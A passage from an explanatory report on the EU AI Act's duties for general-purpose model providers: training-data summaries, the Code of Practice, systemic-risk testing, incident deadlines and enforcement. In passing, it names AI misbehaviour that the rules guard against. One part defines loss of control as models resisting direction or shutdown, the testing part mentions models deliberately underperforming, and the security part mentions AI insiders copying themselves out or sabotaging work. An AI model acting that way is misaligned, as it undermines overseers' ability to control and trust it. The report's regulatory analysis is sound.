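The authors have since extended the work into a public tracker run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, 64 of them graded:

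| Grade | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| A+ to B | 15 | 11 |
| C+ or C | 46 | 26 |
| D+ or lower | 3 | 27 |

No graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta scored above a D+ for usefulness. The top grades went mostly to smaller developers, many of them open-source projects.

A low grade does not mean that a provider broke the law, because the researchers count optional fields as mandatory to reward providers that volunteer more. The method also favours models with simple data. Bria AI's summary scored well partly because the company trains only on licensed material, for which the template requires very little information. However, the overall score is an average across eight sections, so a provider that leaves out its domain list loses marks in only one of them.

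The specific omissions are therefore stronger evidence than the grades. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template requires it. Most named Common Crawl without saying which edition they used. Some, including Mistral, did not identify their crawlers, so website owners cannot block them by name. The lab also had trouble finding the documents. OpenAI's were on a general help page about the AI Act, separate from its model documentation.

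The lab found no summary for another 46 models on the tracker that it believes need one, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This list is preliminary and may be too long, because one summary can cover several models trained on the same data. The found and missing summaries add up to 126, about twice the August total. Some of the increase comes from new releases, and some probably from the lab's plan to count variants of the same model separately.

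In late August 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They included companies that had published no summary or had ignored informal questions. Euractiv, which had interviewed the responsible commissioner, described the safety questions as a separate request to developers of the most advanced models. Huxiu, however, reported that the 30-odd requests concerned systemic risk.

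### Rights holders' complaints and trade secrets

Rights holders who want to know whether a developer used their work often cannot find out, even from a fully completed template. The template does not require a list of individual works, and developers can omit 90% of the domains they scraped. The lawyers Scannell, Moore and Keaveny (2025) described the result as transparency in aggregate in *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. Open Future had proposed exact figures for the size and composition of datasets, and complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission had replaced them with broad ranges.

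Developers reply that their data is a commercial secret. Mistral AI says that keeping its datasets private helps protect its intellectual property and maintain the quality of its models. This argument is most convincing for the exact mixture of sources and the filtering methods, which a competitor could copy. The European Commission accepted the argument for these details and does not require developers to disclose them. It also requires less information about private datasets than about public ones.

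The trade secrets argument is much weaker for the domain list. The Commission weighed trade secrets when it designed the template and still decided to require the largest domains. Article 53 requires providers to use the template, and its explicit protection for trade secrets appears in the duty to inform system builders, not in the duty to publish a summary. A provider that writes "government resources" where the template asks for domain names is therefore disputing a decision the Commission has already made.

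For domains not on the list, the Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site. The AI Office can check whether a provider has completed the template properly, and a breach can lead to a fine. The Office will not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data, so a rights holder has to establish that in court.

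It can be hard for a publisher to show that a model was trained on its work. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot, and the Hungarian court asked the EU's Court of Justice, among other things, whether training on press articles infringes copyright. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on the publisher's articles. His opinion does not bind the Court. Even a complete summary of the training data might not have helped the publisher, since it would have listed the publisher's site only if the site was among the top 10% of domains that Google scraped.

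## Extra duties for the most capable models in the EU

A provider whose model is in the upper tier has four duties on top of those that apply to every provider. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires it to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level that may come from the model's development, sale or use;
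- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible corrective measures, to the AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities "without undue delay";
- give the model and its physical infrastructure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection.

Words such as "adequate" leave a provider unsure how much it has to do. Most of the detail is in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which turns the four duties into ten commitments. A provider may rely on the code to show compliance until a European technical standard replaces it. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models.

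Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example has signed the code, notified the Commission about the model on 1 March and plans to release it on 1 September.

### The safety framework

The developer first needs a written safety and security framework that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks across its models. It must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, which in this case means by 29 March. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

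The framework must define risk tiers and outline the safeguards the developer will need at each one. It must list the points during training when the developer will run quick checks, and allocate responsibility for risk within the company. It must also estimate when the developer will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached so far. A template from METR (2025), a research group that evaluates AI models, marks which parts of a framework come from the code's explicit list and which come from its general requirement to describe safety processes.

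The code allows different management structures but describes one that it presumes sufficient. In that structure, a board committee oversees systemic risk, and at least one executive who does not run research or product development monitors how the company manages it.

The developer must review the framework at least every 12 months after release, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident suggests it is inadequate. Each new version needs a changelog explaining what changed and why.

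### Identifying risks and testing the model

The developer must always assess four risks, which Samwald and colleagues define as follows:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents involving such weapons or materials easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables sophisticated cyberattacks on a large scale, including on critical infrastructure.
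- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

It must also look for any other risks that meet the Act's definition of systemic risk. For each risk, it writes scenarios of how harm could occur, gathers evidence, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate".

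To test for biological risk, a provider might recruit people with no laboratory training, give the model to half of them and a search engine to the rest, and compare how many steps of a harmless stand-in procedure each group completes. The code lists this kind of experiment, called a human uplift study, as an example of a suitable method, but providers can choose others.

Whichever tests it chooses, the developer must try to bring out the model's full abilities. It must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and use techniques that reduce the chance of the model deliberately underperforming. Testers should, where appropriate, get the version with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, which the code considers to be at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Some testing must be open-ended, so that testers can find unexpected behaviour.

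### When the code requires outside evaluators

As well as running its own tests, the developer must have qualified outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must be independent of the developer in finances, operations and management, and free to reach their own conclusions.

The code excuses a developer that cannot find qualified evaluators despite searching early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

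It also exempts a model from outside evaluation of a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. For example, a smaller version of a developer's earlier model qualifies if it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, creates no materially different scenario for harm and has no known feature that would materially increase the risk.

The model used for comparison will normally have gone through the full process. However, a model already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025 can also be used, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A developer could therefore skip outside evaluation by comparing its new model with one that no outsider has evaluated. This gap should matter less over time, because new leading models will usually outperform those of mid-2025.

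Independent evaluation continues after release. Unless the "similarly safe or safer" exemption applies, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning, the evaluators must be able to read it. The developer must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the code's rules of conduct, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

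### Risk tiers, safeguards and the decision to release

For each of the four compulsory risks, the developer must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. For other risks, it may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, has levels called High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. For a model that reaches Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

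Suppose the developer in the example sets a biological risk tier at the point where novices with the model complete twice as many steps as novices with a search engine. The code requires a safety margin because tests can miss abilities, models can improve after testing, and people can get around safeguards. The developer therefore decides to act when novices with the model complete 1.7 times as many steps.

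In the trial, the version without safeguards scores 1.8. The developer must apply the safeguards its framework lists for that tier, such as filtering the training data, blocking dangerous requests or limiting access to vetted users. It then repeats the assessment. If the version with safeguards scores 1.1 and testers trying to break the safeguards make little progress, the developer can conclude that the biological risk is acceptable. It must reach the same conclusion about every other identified risk and about the overall risk before it releases the model. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict its release until it has reduced the risk.

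To meet the minimum security standard, the developer must plan for outside attackers roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It must also plan for insiders, including AI models that try to copy themselves out of the company's systems or sabotage its work. It must be able to withstand a foreign intelligence service only if it should expect one to attack.

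The code lists security measures, including encryption, multi-factor authentication and background checks, but developers may use alternatives that achieve the same purpose. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The commitment also ends once the developer publishes the model's own weights, because they no longer need protection from theft.

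### Reporting to the AI Office and monitoring after release

By 1 September the AI Office must have access to a Model Report. The report describes the model and the risk assessment, explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable, and states the foreseeable conditions under which that conclusion would no longer hold. It includes the evaluation results, any available reports from outside evaluators, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The Office can use the samples to check whether it agrees with the developer's interpretation.

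If the Office thinks the developer is acting in good faith, the full report can arrive up to 15 business days late, but the developer must send an interim version without delay, including its reasons for going ahead. The code does not require the developer to wait for the Office's approval, so the developer can release the model on the day it delivers the report.

After release, the developer monitors how people use the model, for example through user feedback, rewards for reporting flaws and searches of public forums for signs of misuse. It must update the report if it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds. If a change to the model requires an updated report, the developer must finish updating the report before putting the new version on the market. For its most capable models, the developer must also send the Office an updated report at least every six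 months, with some exceptions.

The public may see much less, because developers have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They can also remove sensitive commercial information.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Act's "without undue delay" contains no number of days. Samwald and colleagues set these deadlines for the first report to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities:

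| Harm to which the model contributed | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU fundamental rights rules | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the developer knows, or suspects with "reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. This may be long after the harm. For example, if criminals used the model in August to disable a power grid permanently, and police first told the developer on 10 October, its first report would be due by 12 October. The developer can miss a deadline only in exceptional circumstances.

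The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role and the developer's response. The developer sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report that includes the root cause within 60 days after that. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

A near miss does not trigger these deadlines. It can, however, oblige the developer to reassess the model and update its Model Report.

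### What the statute fixes and what the provider decides

A provider's discretion is widest in deciding how much risk is acceptable and narrowest in reporting incidents.

| Duty | Fixed by Article 55 | Added by the code | Left to the provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art methods and adversarial testing | Quality standards and, usually, outside evaluators | Which tests to run and which qualified evaluators to use |
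| Systemic risk | Assessment and mitigation | Four compulsory risks, measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where each tier begins, the size of the margin and how much risk is acceptable |
| Serious incidents | Reporting without undue delay | Deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Whether it has enough evidence to suspect its model's involvement |
| Security | "Adequate" protection | A minimum set of attackers and a list of measures | Which further attackers to expect and which equivalent measures to use |

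Only the duties in the second column come from the statute. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a provider had followed its own framework and still failed to mitigate a systemic risk.

### Whether companies should set their own acceptable risk

The developer in the example chose its own biological risk tier, safety margin and acceptable level of risk. Because it earns money only if it releases the model, it has a reason to choose lenient limits. A critic could fairly object that the most important safety duty then only requires a company to follow limits it set itself.

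Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that several measured risk relative to competitors. They warned that this could let the whole industry lower its standards. The code contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful, although a provider may consider what other available models can do when it analyses a risk.

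The best argument against fixed limits is that the science can't yet support them. Suppose the Act allowed no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year that a model would contribute to an attack killing a thousand people. Nobody could check compliance, because there is no record of such attacks from which to calculate a rate, and any estimate would depend on a long series of guesses. A maximum test score would be easier to check but would soon become outdated. When Anthropic announced that it intended to sign the code, it made the related argument that flexible safety standards could preserve innovation.

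Developers can also use scientific uncertainty as an excuse to ignore a risk. In its framework, the Canadian developer Cohere left out the risk of models acting autonomously or copying themselves, arguing that research on the likelihood of such harm was still immature. A signatory with an upper-tier model could not do this, because the code requires it to assess the risk of loss of control.

The uncertainty is a good reason not to write a number into the Act, but it does not justify leaving the provider as the only judge. The code tries to limit the provider's freedom by requiring it to write down and justify its criteria before release. This protection is fairly weak. If the developer in the example disliked its trial result of 1.8, it could revise its framework and move the tier from 2 to 3. It would have to justify the new tier, explain the change in the changelog and send the new version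 to the AI Office within five business days, but it would not need permission. Protection against self-interested choices therefore depends on the Office's willingness to reject a poor justification.

### What published frameworks and reviews show

The full frameworks and Model Reports held by the AI Office would best show whether providers meet these duties. The Act's confidentiality rules protect these documents, so outsiders have to rely on what companies publish.

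Many companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so, of the twenty that had made a commitment at or after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Some have since written separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers all four compulsory risks. It serves as the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the EU code and as the company's framework under California's law on frontier models. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements.

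Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve voluntary frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. Two researchers gave the initial scores and two others checked them for consistency.

| Framework | Overall score |
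|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft | 18% |
| Amazon | 18% |
| xAI | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

These scores do not measure compliance with the code. The researchers deliberately chose an ambitious standard, and they assessed Anthropic's general safety policy instead of the compliance framework it published in December 2025 for California's law. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company that came third, to write its framework. But a company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median of 18%. Much of the shortfall is therefore not due to an impossible standard.

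Several of the weaknesses concern things the code requires. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. All scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors.

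A written commitment does not prove that a company keeps it. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. A company may also do more than its framework describes.

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The experts assessed the companies' practices as well as their promises, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For safety frameworks, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Mistral, Europe's leading developer, received an F because it had not published a framework.

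The grades depend partly on method. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study, which covered only written commitments, but lower in the index. The two reviews differ less on the underlying problems, as both found few quantitative thresholds and unclear authority over release decisions. At OpenAI, for example, senior leaders can reject the internal safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees their decisions.

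According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models approached specified danger thresholds. Anthropic had replaced a commitment to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on what its competitors did. It had also promised outside reviews of its risk reports, and the reviewers still judged its framework the most detailed. A signatory of the code cannot drop the commitment to stop when it finds a risk unacceptable, but it can revise the criteria it uses to decide whether a risk is unacceptable.

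The gap between practice and the code may be largest in outside evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had paid some of their outside testers. Such payments do not necessarily breach the code, which rules out financial dependence but sets no fee above which a tester counts as dependent. None of the nine companies had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model the index assessed, so the trial in the example goes beyond what leading developers were doing in mid-2026.

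The evidence for the index dates from two months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and some companies may have improved their practices since. The institute had already concluded in its *AI Safety Index* (2025) that companies' safety practices fell below the code's standard, so the problem had lasted at least six months.

OpenAI was the only company to disclose when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, and it reported that the tests were finished only after a period of broad internal use. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that the Act does not state explicitly whether its risk duties cover internal use.

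## The legal force of the EU code of practice and guidelines

Many of the most specific rules in the previous two sections come from the code of practice, not the AI Act. They include the four risks that signatories must assess and the two-day deadline for reporting serious disruption of critical infrastructure. No provider has to sign the code, and the Commission cannot fine a company simply for departing from it. The code still has legal weight because the Act lets providers use it as evidence of compliance and requires more from those that don't.

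### From voluntary document to evidence of compliance

Article 56 of the Act requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The OECD's *EU General-Purpose AI (GPAI) Code of Practice* (2026) classes the resulting code as co-regulation, in which public authorities and private parties share the work of making rules. Providers can rely on a finished code only after the Commission has assessed whether it covers those duties and published its conclusion.

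On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began, the Commission found that the code met the Act's adequacy requirements, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*. The Commission left the code open to later monitoring and adaptation. The AI Board confirmed the code's adequacy in a separate assessment.

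A provider may now rely on the code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard replaces it. Articles 53 and 55, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), require a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard to "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance". The duties are the same either way, so Google, which signed the code, and Meta, which refused to, must both assess the systemic risks of an upper-tier model.

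The code's legal basis was less secure in its first year than it appeared. Articles 53 and 55 refer to an "approved" code, but Article 56 contained both an adequacy assessment and a separate procedure for approval by a Commission implementing act. Either could be read as the approval required, and the Commission's own documents supported both readings. If approval meant an implementing act, signatories had no approved code to rely on, because the Commission had carried out only the adequacy assessment.

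The July 2026 amendments removed most of the doubt. They deleted the implementing act, and their preamble, published by EUR-Lex, says that providers should be able to rely on codes assessed as adequate. Minor drafting problems remain. Articles 53 and 55 still contain the word "approved", and the preamble cites Article 54(2), on authorised representatives, evidently in error for Article 55(2).

The amendments also reduced the member states' role. The AI Office and the AI Board used to assess codes together, but now the Commission decides, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

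### Code, guidelines, standards and implementing acts

| Instrument | Who writes it | Effect for a provider | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice | Independent experts, in a process run by the AI Office | A recognised way to demonstrate compliance | In use since August 2025 |
| Guidelines | The Commission | Show how the Commission reads the law | In use since July 2025 |
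| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies | Presumption of conformity | None appears to exist for these models |
| Implementing act | The Commission, after a vote by member states' representatives | Binding rules | None adopted |

The guidelines give the Commission's answers to questions the Act leaves open, such as how much computing makes a model general-purpose. They do not bind courts, so a provider can argue against the 10²³ FLOP threshold, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means. However, general principles of EU law, such as equal treatment, limit the Commission's ability to depart from its own published guidelines.

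A harmonised standard would give a provider more legal protection than the code does. The Commission would have to presume that a provider following the standard meets the duties the standard covers, and would need evidence to conclude otherwise. The preamble to the July 2026 amendments states that codes give no such presumption. However, standards take time to produce because European standards bodies work by consensus, and the Commission had not asked them for one on general-purpose models when the code came into use.

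The Act originally allowed the Commission to give a code "general validity within the Union" through an implementing act, without defining that phrase. On one plausible reading, the code would have become the only way for any provider to show compliance, so Meta would have had to follow it even without signing it. Parliament and the Council deleted this power in July 2026 because they considered it unnecessary for documents with "limited legal effect".

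The Commission still has a fallback power to write "common rules" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55, which it can use if a code could not be finalised by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office finds the code inadequate. Neither has happened. A future negative assessment might allow the Commission to use this power, although the reference to August 2025 makes that arguable.

The template for summaries of training data is separate from the code and compulsory, so a company that refuses to sign the code must still use the template. The two are easy to confuse because the AI Office published both in July 2025 and Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) discusses them alongside the guidelines.

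### Who drafted the code

The AI Office invited participants to help draw up the code on 30 July 2024, two days before the Act entered into force. It received 427 responses to a consultation, and nearly 1,000 people attended the opening meeting that September. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from over 1,000 stakeholders, including developers, academics, rights holders and civil society groups.

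The AI Office chose unpaid experts to write the code. Most came from computer science or AI governance, and most worked at institutions outside the EU. They wrote three public drafts and a final version, which appeared on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the legal deadline. Unlike a standards committee, they did not need consensus, so they could adopt rules that many participants opposed.

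Model providers had better access to the experts than anyone else. The AI Office invited them to dedicated workshops with the experts, while other participants could normally speak to the experts only at four large meetings, where few got the chance. One defence is that only providers owe the duties, and that Article 56 gives them a larger role by letting other groups only "support the process". The experts could also meet anyone who asked. But they signed confidentiality declarations that run until July 2030, so outsiders cannot easily find out who persuaded them to make particular changes.

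### What changed between drafts

The second draft, of December 2024, grew from the first draft's 36 pages to 66 and added key performance indicators to measure whether signatories kept their commitments. The third, of March 2025, dropped the indicators and sharpened the reporting commitments, according to Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. That draft had 18 commitments, 16 of them for upper-tier models, while the final code has 12, ten of them for upper-tier models.

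Civil society groups objected most to a change in the list of risks. The second draft required upper-tier providers to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third made this optional, and the risk is not among the four that the final code requires them to assess. Some members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested, although leading members later called the final version a compromise that kept the core protections.

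In early 2025, Google criticised the draft code's provisions on copyright and outside testing as going beyond the Act, and Meta called the requirements unworkable. The final code kept outside testing, with the exemptions described in the previous section. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that the US administration had accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

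Dropping the performance indicators probably weakened the code more than dropping six commitments, some of which the drafters may have merged. Signatories benefit from the code only if they follow it, and without agreed measures the AI Office has to judge compliance largely from companies' own descriptions. Article 56 provides for indicators only "as appropriate", so the drafters were entitled to leave them out.

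### Who has signed, and who has not

Some 26 companies signed at the start, according to Euronews (2025). In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page showed these positions:

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI, Cohere, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Almawave, Domyn, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo, AI Studio Delta |
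| Signed the safety and security chapter only | xAI |

An April 2026 copy of the European Commission's list of code of practice signatories had 28 full signatories. Since then, one company has joined and eight small companies, such as Lawise and Virtuo Turing, have disappeared from the list, but no major developer has left. The Commission does not appear to have explained the removals. Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were on neither the April list nor the later one.

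Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign the code. It argued that the code would hold back innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, added that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The objection about scope has some basis, since the code contains many details that the Act does not, such as fixed reporting deadlines. Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason for refusing, because a company that does not sign has to persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

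xAI said that it supports AI safety and would therefore sign that chapter, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It described other parts of the Act and the code as profoundly harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions as overreach. Article 56 allows providers of lower-tier models to sign up only to the general duties. It does not mention the reverse, which is what xAI chose, but the Commission accepted the partial signature. xAI must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

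### The taskforce and the lack of a revision

Signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. Its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft. *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that it first met on 30 January 2026 and coordinates on guidance, technical developments and research. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, members and the AI Office discussed how to carry out particular measures in the safety and copyright chapters, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. A company that refuses to sign therefore probably learns how the Office interprets the text later than signatories do.

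The code itself appears unchanged since July 2025. The Commission expects to review it at least every two years, which suggests a review by mid-2027. A separate code on labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission assessed as adequate in July 2026, did not amend the original code.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) explains a single commitment in the code, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, as a lawyer would interpret legislation, and offers providers a detailed checklist. The checklist is not law, but a signatory that ignores it will probably have to explain why.

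### Two providers with identical conduct

Suppose a rival of the developer with the 400-billion-parameter model took all the same steps but did not sign the code. Both companies got the same results in the biological trial from the previous section, 1.8 without safeguards and 1.1 with them, and both used qualified outside evaluators. The AI Office asks each company to prove that it assessed the risk adequately under Article 55.

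The signatory sends its safety framework and Model Report and says it relied on the code. Because the Commission has already accepted that the code covers Article 55, the Office can focus on whether the company followed the code. It might ask how long the evaluators had, or whether the company applied the safeguards its framework promised. Real signatories prepare for such questions. Two days before enforcement began, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) described how OpenAI had matched its practices to the code.

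The rival can send the same results, but it must also explain why its methods are good enough. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis, which compares a company's measures with those in the code. Here the analysis would find no gaps, so the rival should pass. If the Office rejected the rival's evidence only because the rival had not signed the code, the Office would be treating a voluntary code as compulsory, and the rival would have strong grounds to challenge the decision in court.

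If two companies behave identically and only one has signed the code, signing should therefore affect how much work each has to do, but not the result. According to the guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests for information. If the Commission later found that both companies were in breach, it could also set a lower fine for the signatory in light of its commitments.

In practice, the code may be becoming the standard for all providers, including those that haven't signed it. Mätzler writes that the AI Office's first formal requests, in August 2026, showed that it expected providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". The Act's requirement is slightly different, because providers must comply with Articles 53 and 55. A non-signatory with a sound method that the code's drafters never considered should still be able to show compliance.

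If neither company used outside evaluators and no exemption applied, however, the signatory has broken a specific commitment, which the Office can easily establish. It can no longer rely on the code to show compliance on that point and must argue, like its rival, that its own testing met the Act's state-of-the-art standard. Its position is more awkward than the rival's because it had agreed in writing to use outside evaluators. The rival made no such commitment, but it must still explain why it went without a check that most leading developers have accepted.

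Providers that sign the code can still face questions from the Commission. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, for more information about recent safety incidents. It also describes an open letter in which The Future Society and other groups warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Without that capacity, the AI Office would have to accept the figure of 1.1 from both companies without checking it.

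## How the EU enforces the duties

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive powers to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission exercises these powers through the AI Office, which the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes as having "sole authority" over these rules. National regulators supervise most AI systems, but a regulator investigating a high-risk system, such as recruitment software, may be unable to get the information it needs about the underlying model. Under the Commission's text of *Article 75*, the regulator can then ask the AI Office for that information, and the Office has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant.

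Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, contrasts the AI Act's single supervisor for model providers with EU data protection law, where 27 national authorities share the work and some have too few staff. The AI Act avoids that fragmentation, but the single supervisor's capacity limits what the EU can check.

### Three dates and a year without sanctions

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company that released one model in July 2025 and another that September therefore has a different deadline for each. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises providers to record which date applies to each model and why.

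During the year without sanctions, the AI Office helped providers apply the rules, received information from them and held what it calls technical compliance dialogues. It could ask for more but could not require it. Stan reported, for example, that Anthropic agreed to share its Mythos model only in June 2026, after the EU had sought access for months. Leading developers also released models without proper summaries of their training data, and could not be fined for it at the time.

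The Commission can now act against a provider that still has no summary, because the breach is continuing. The Commission probably could not fine a provider for a breach that ended before August 2026, because the article on fines did not yet apply.

### How a case starts

Suppose the software firm behind the furniture shop's assistant switches to the 400-billion-parameter model. The firm then finds that the model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks stop working when the model can use tools. It tells the developer, which does nothing.

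The AI Office might find the problem through its own monitoring, which can include checking whether providers follow a code of practice (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*). The Act's scientific panel could also send the Office a "qualified alert" about the model, or an employee of the developer could report the problem anonymously.

As a downstream provider, the software firm can complain formally about breaches of Articles 53 to 55 through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It has to explain why it qualifies, set out the facts and name the provisions it thinks the developer has broken. It sends the signed form by email, and the Commission encourages supporting evidence.

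The firm cannot complain anonymously. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the developer can get access to the file when defending itself, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing a case. A small firm may not want to accuse a supplier it depends on, so the Commission could receive few complaints even if problems are common.

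The Commission promises to examine each complaint but sets itself no deadline. If it opens proceedings because of a complaint and later wants to close them without a fine, it must first let the firm give its views.

### From questions to testing

The AI Office will probably begin by talking to the provider. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office still prefers technical compliance dialogues as its first tool. The Act also allows a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests information, access or corrective measures, but does not require one, so a provider cannot delay a request by demanding a dialogue.

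If talks with the developer fail, the Commission can request the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. Under the European Commission's *Article 91* text, the request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines for wrong or incomplete answers. The developer's lawyers may reply, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work.

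The AI Office can next test the model under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, but must first consult the AI Board. It can evaluate any general-purpose model if the documents are not enough to assess compliance. It can also evaluate an upper-tier model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. In the example, the Office could use the second ground before it has exhausted its requests for documents.

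The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July 2026. These procedural rules took effect on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. They let the Commission demand much more than an ordinary customer's access:

- the model's weights and source code;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using it;
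- any level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

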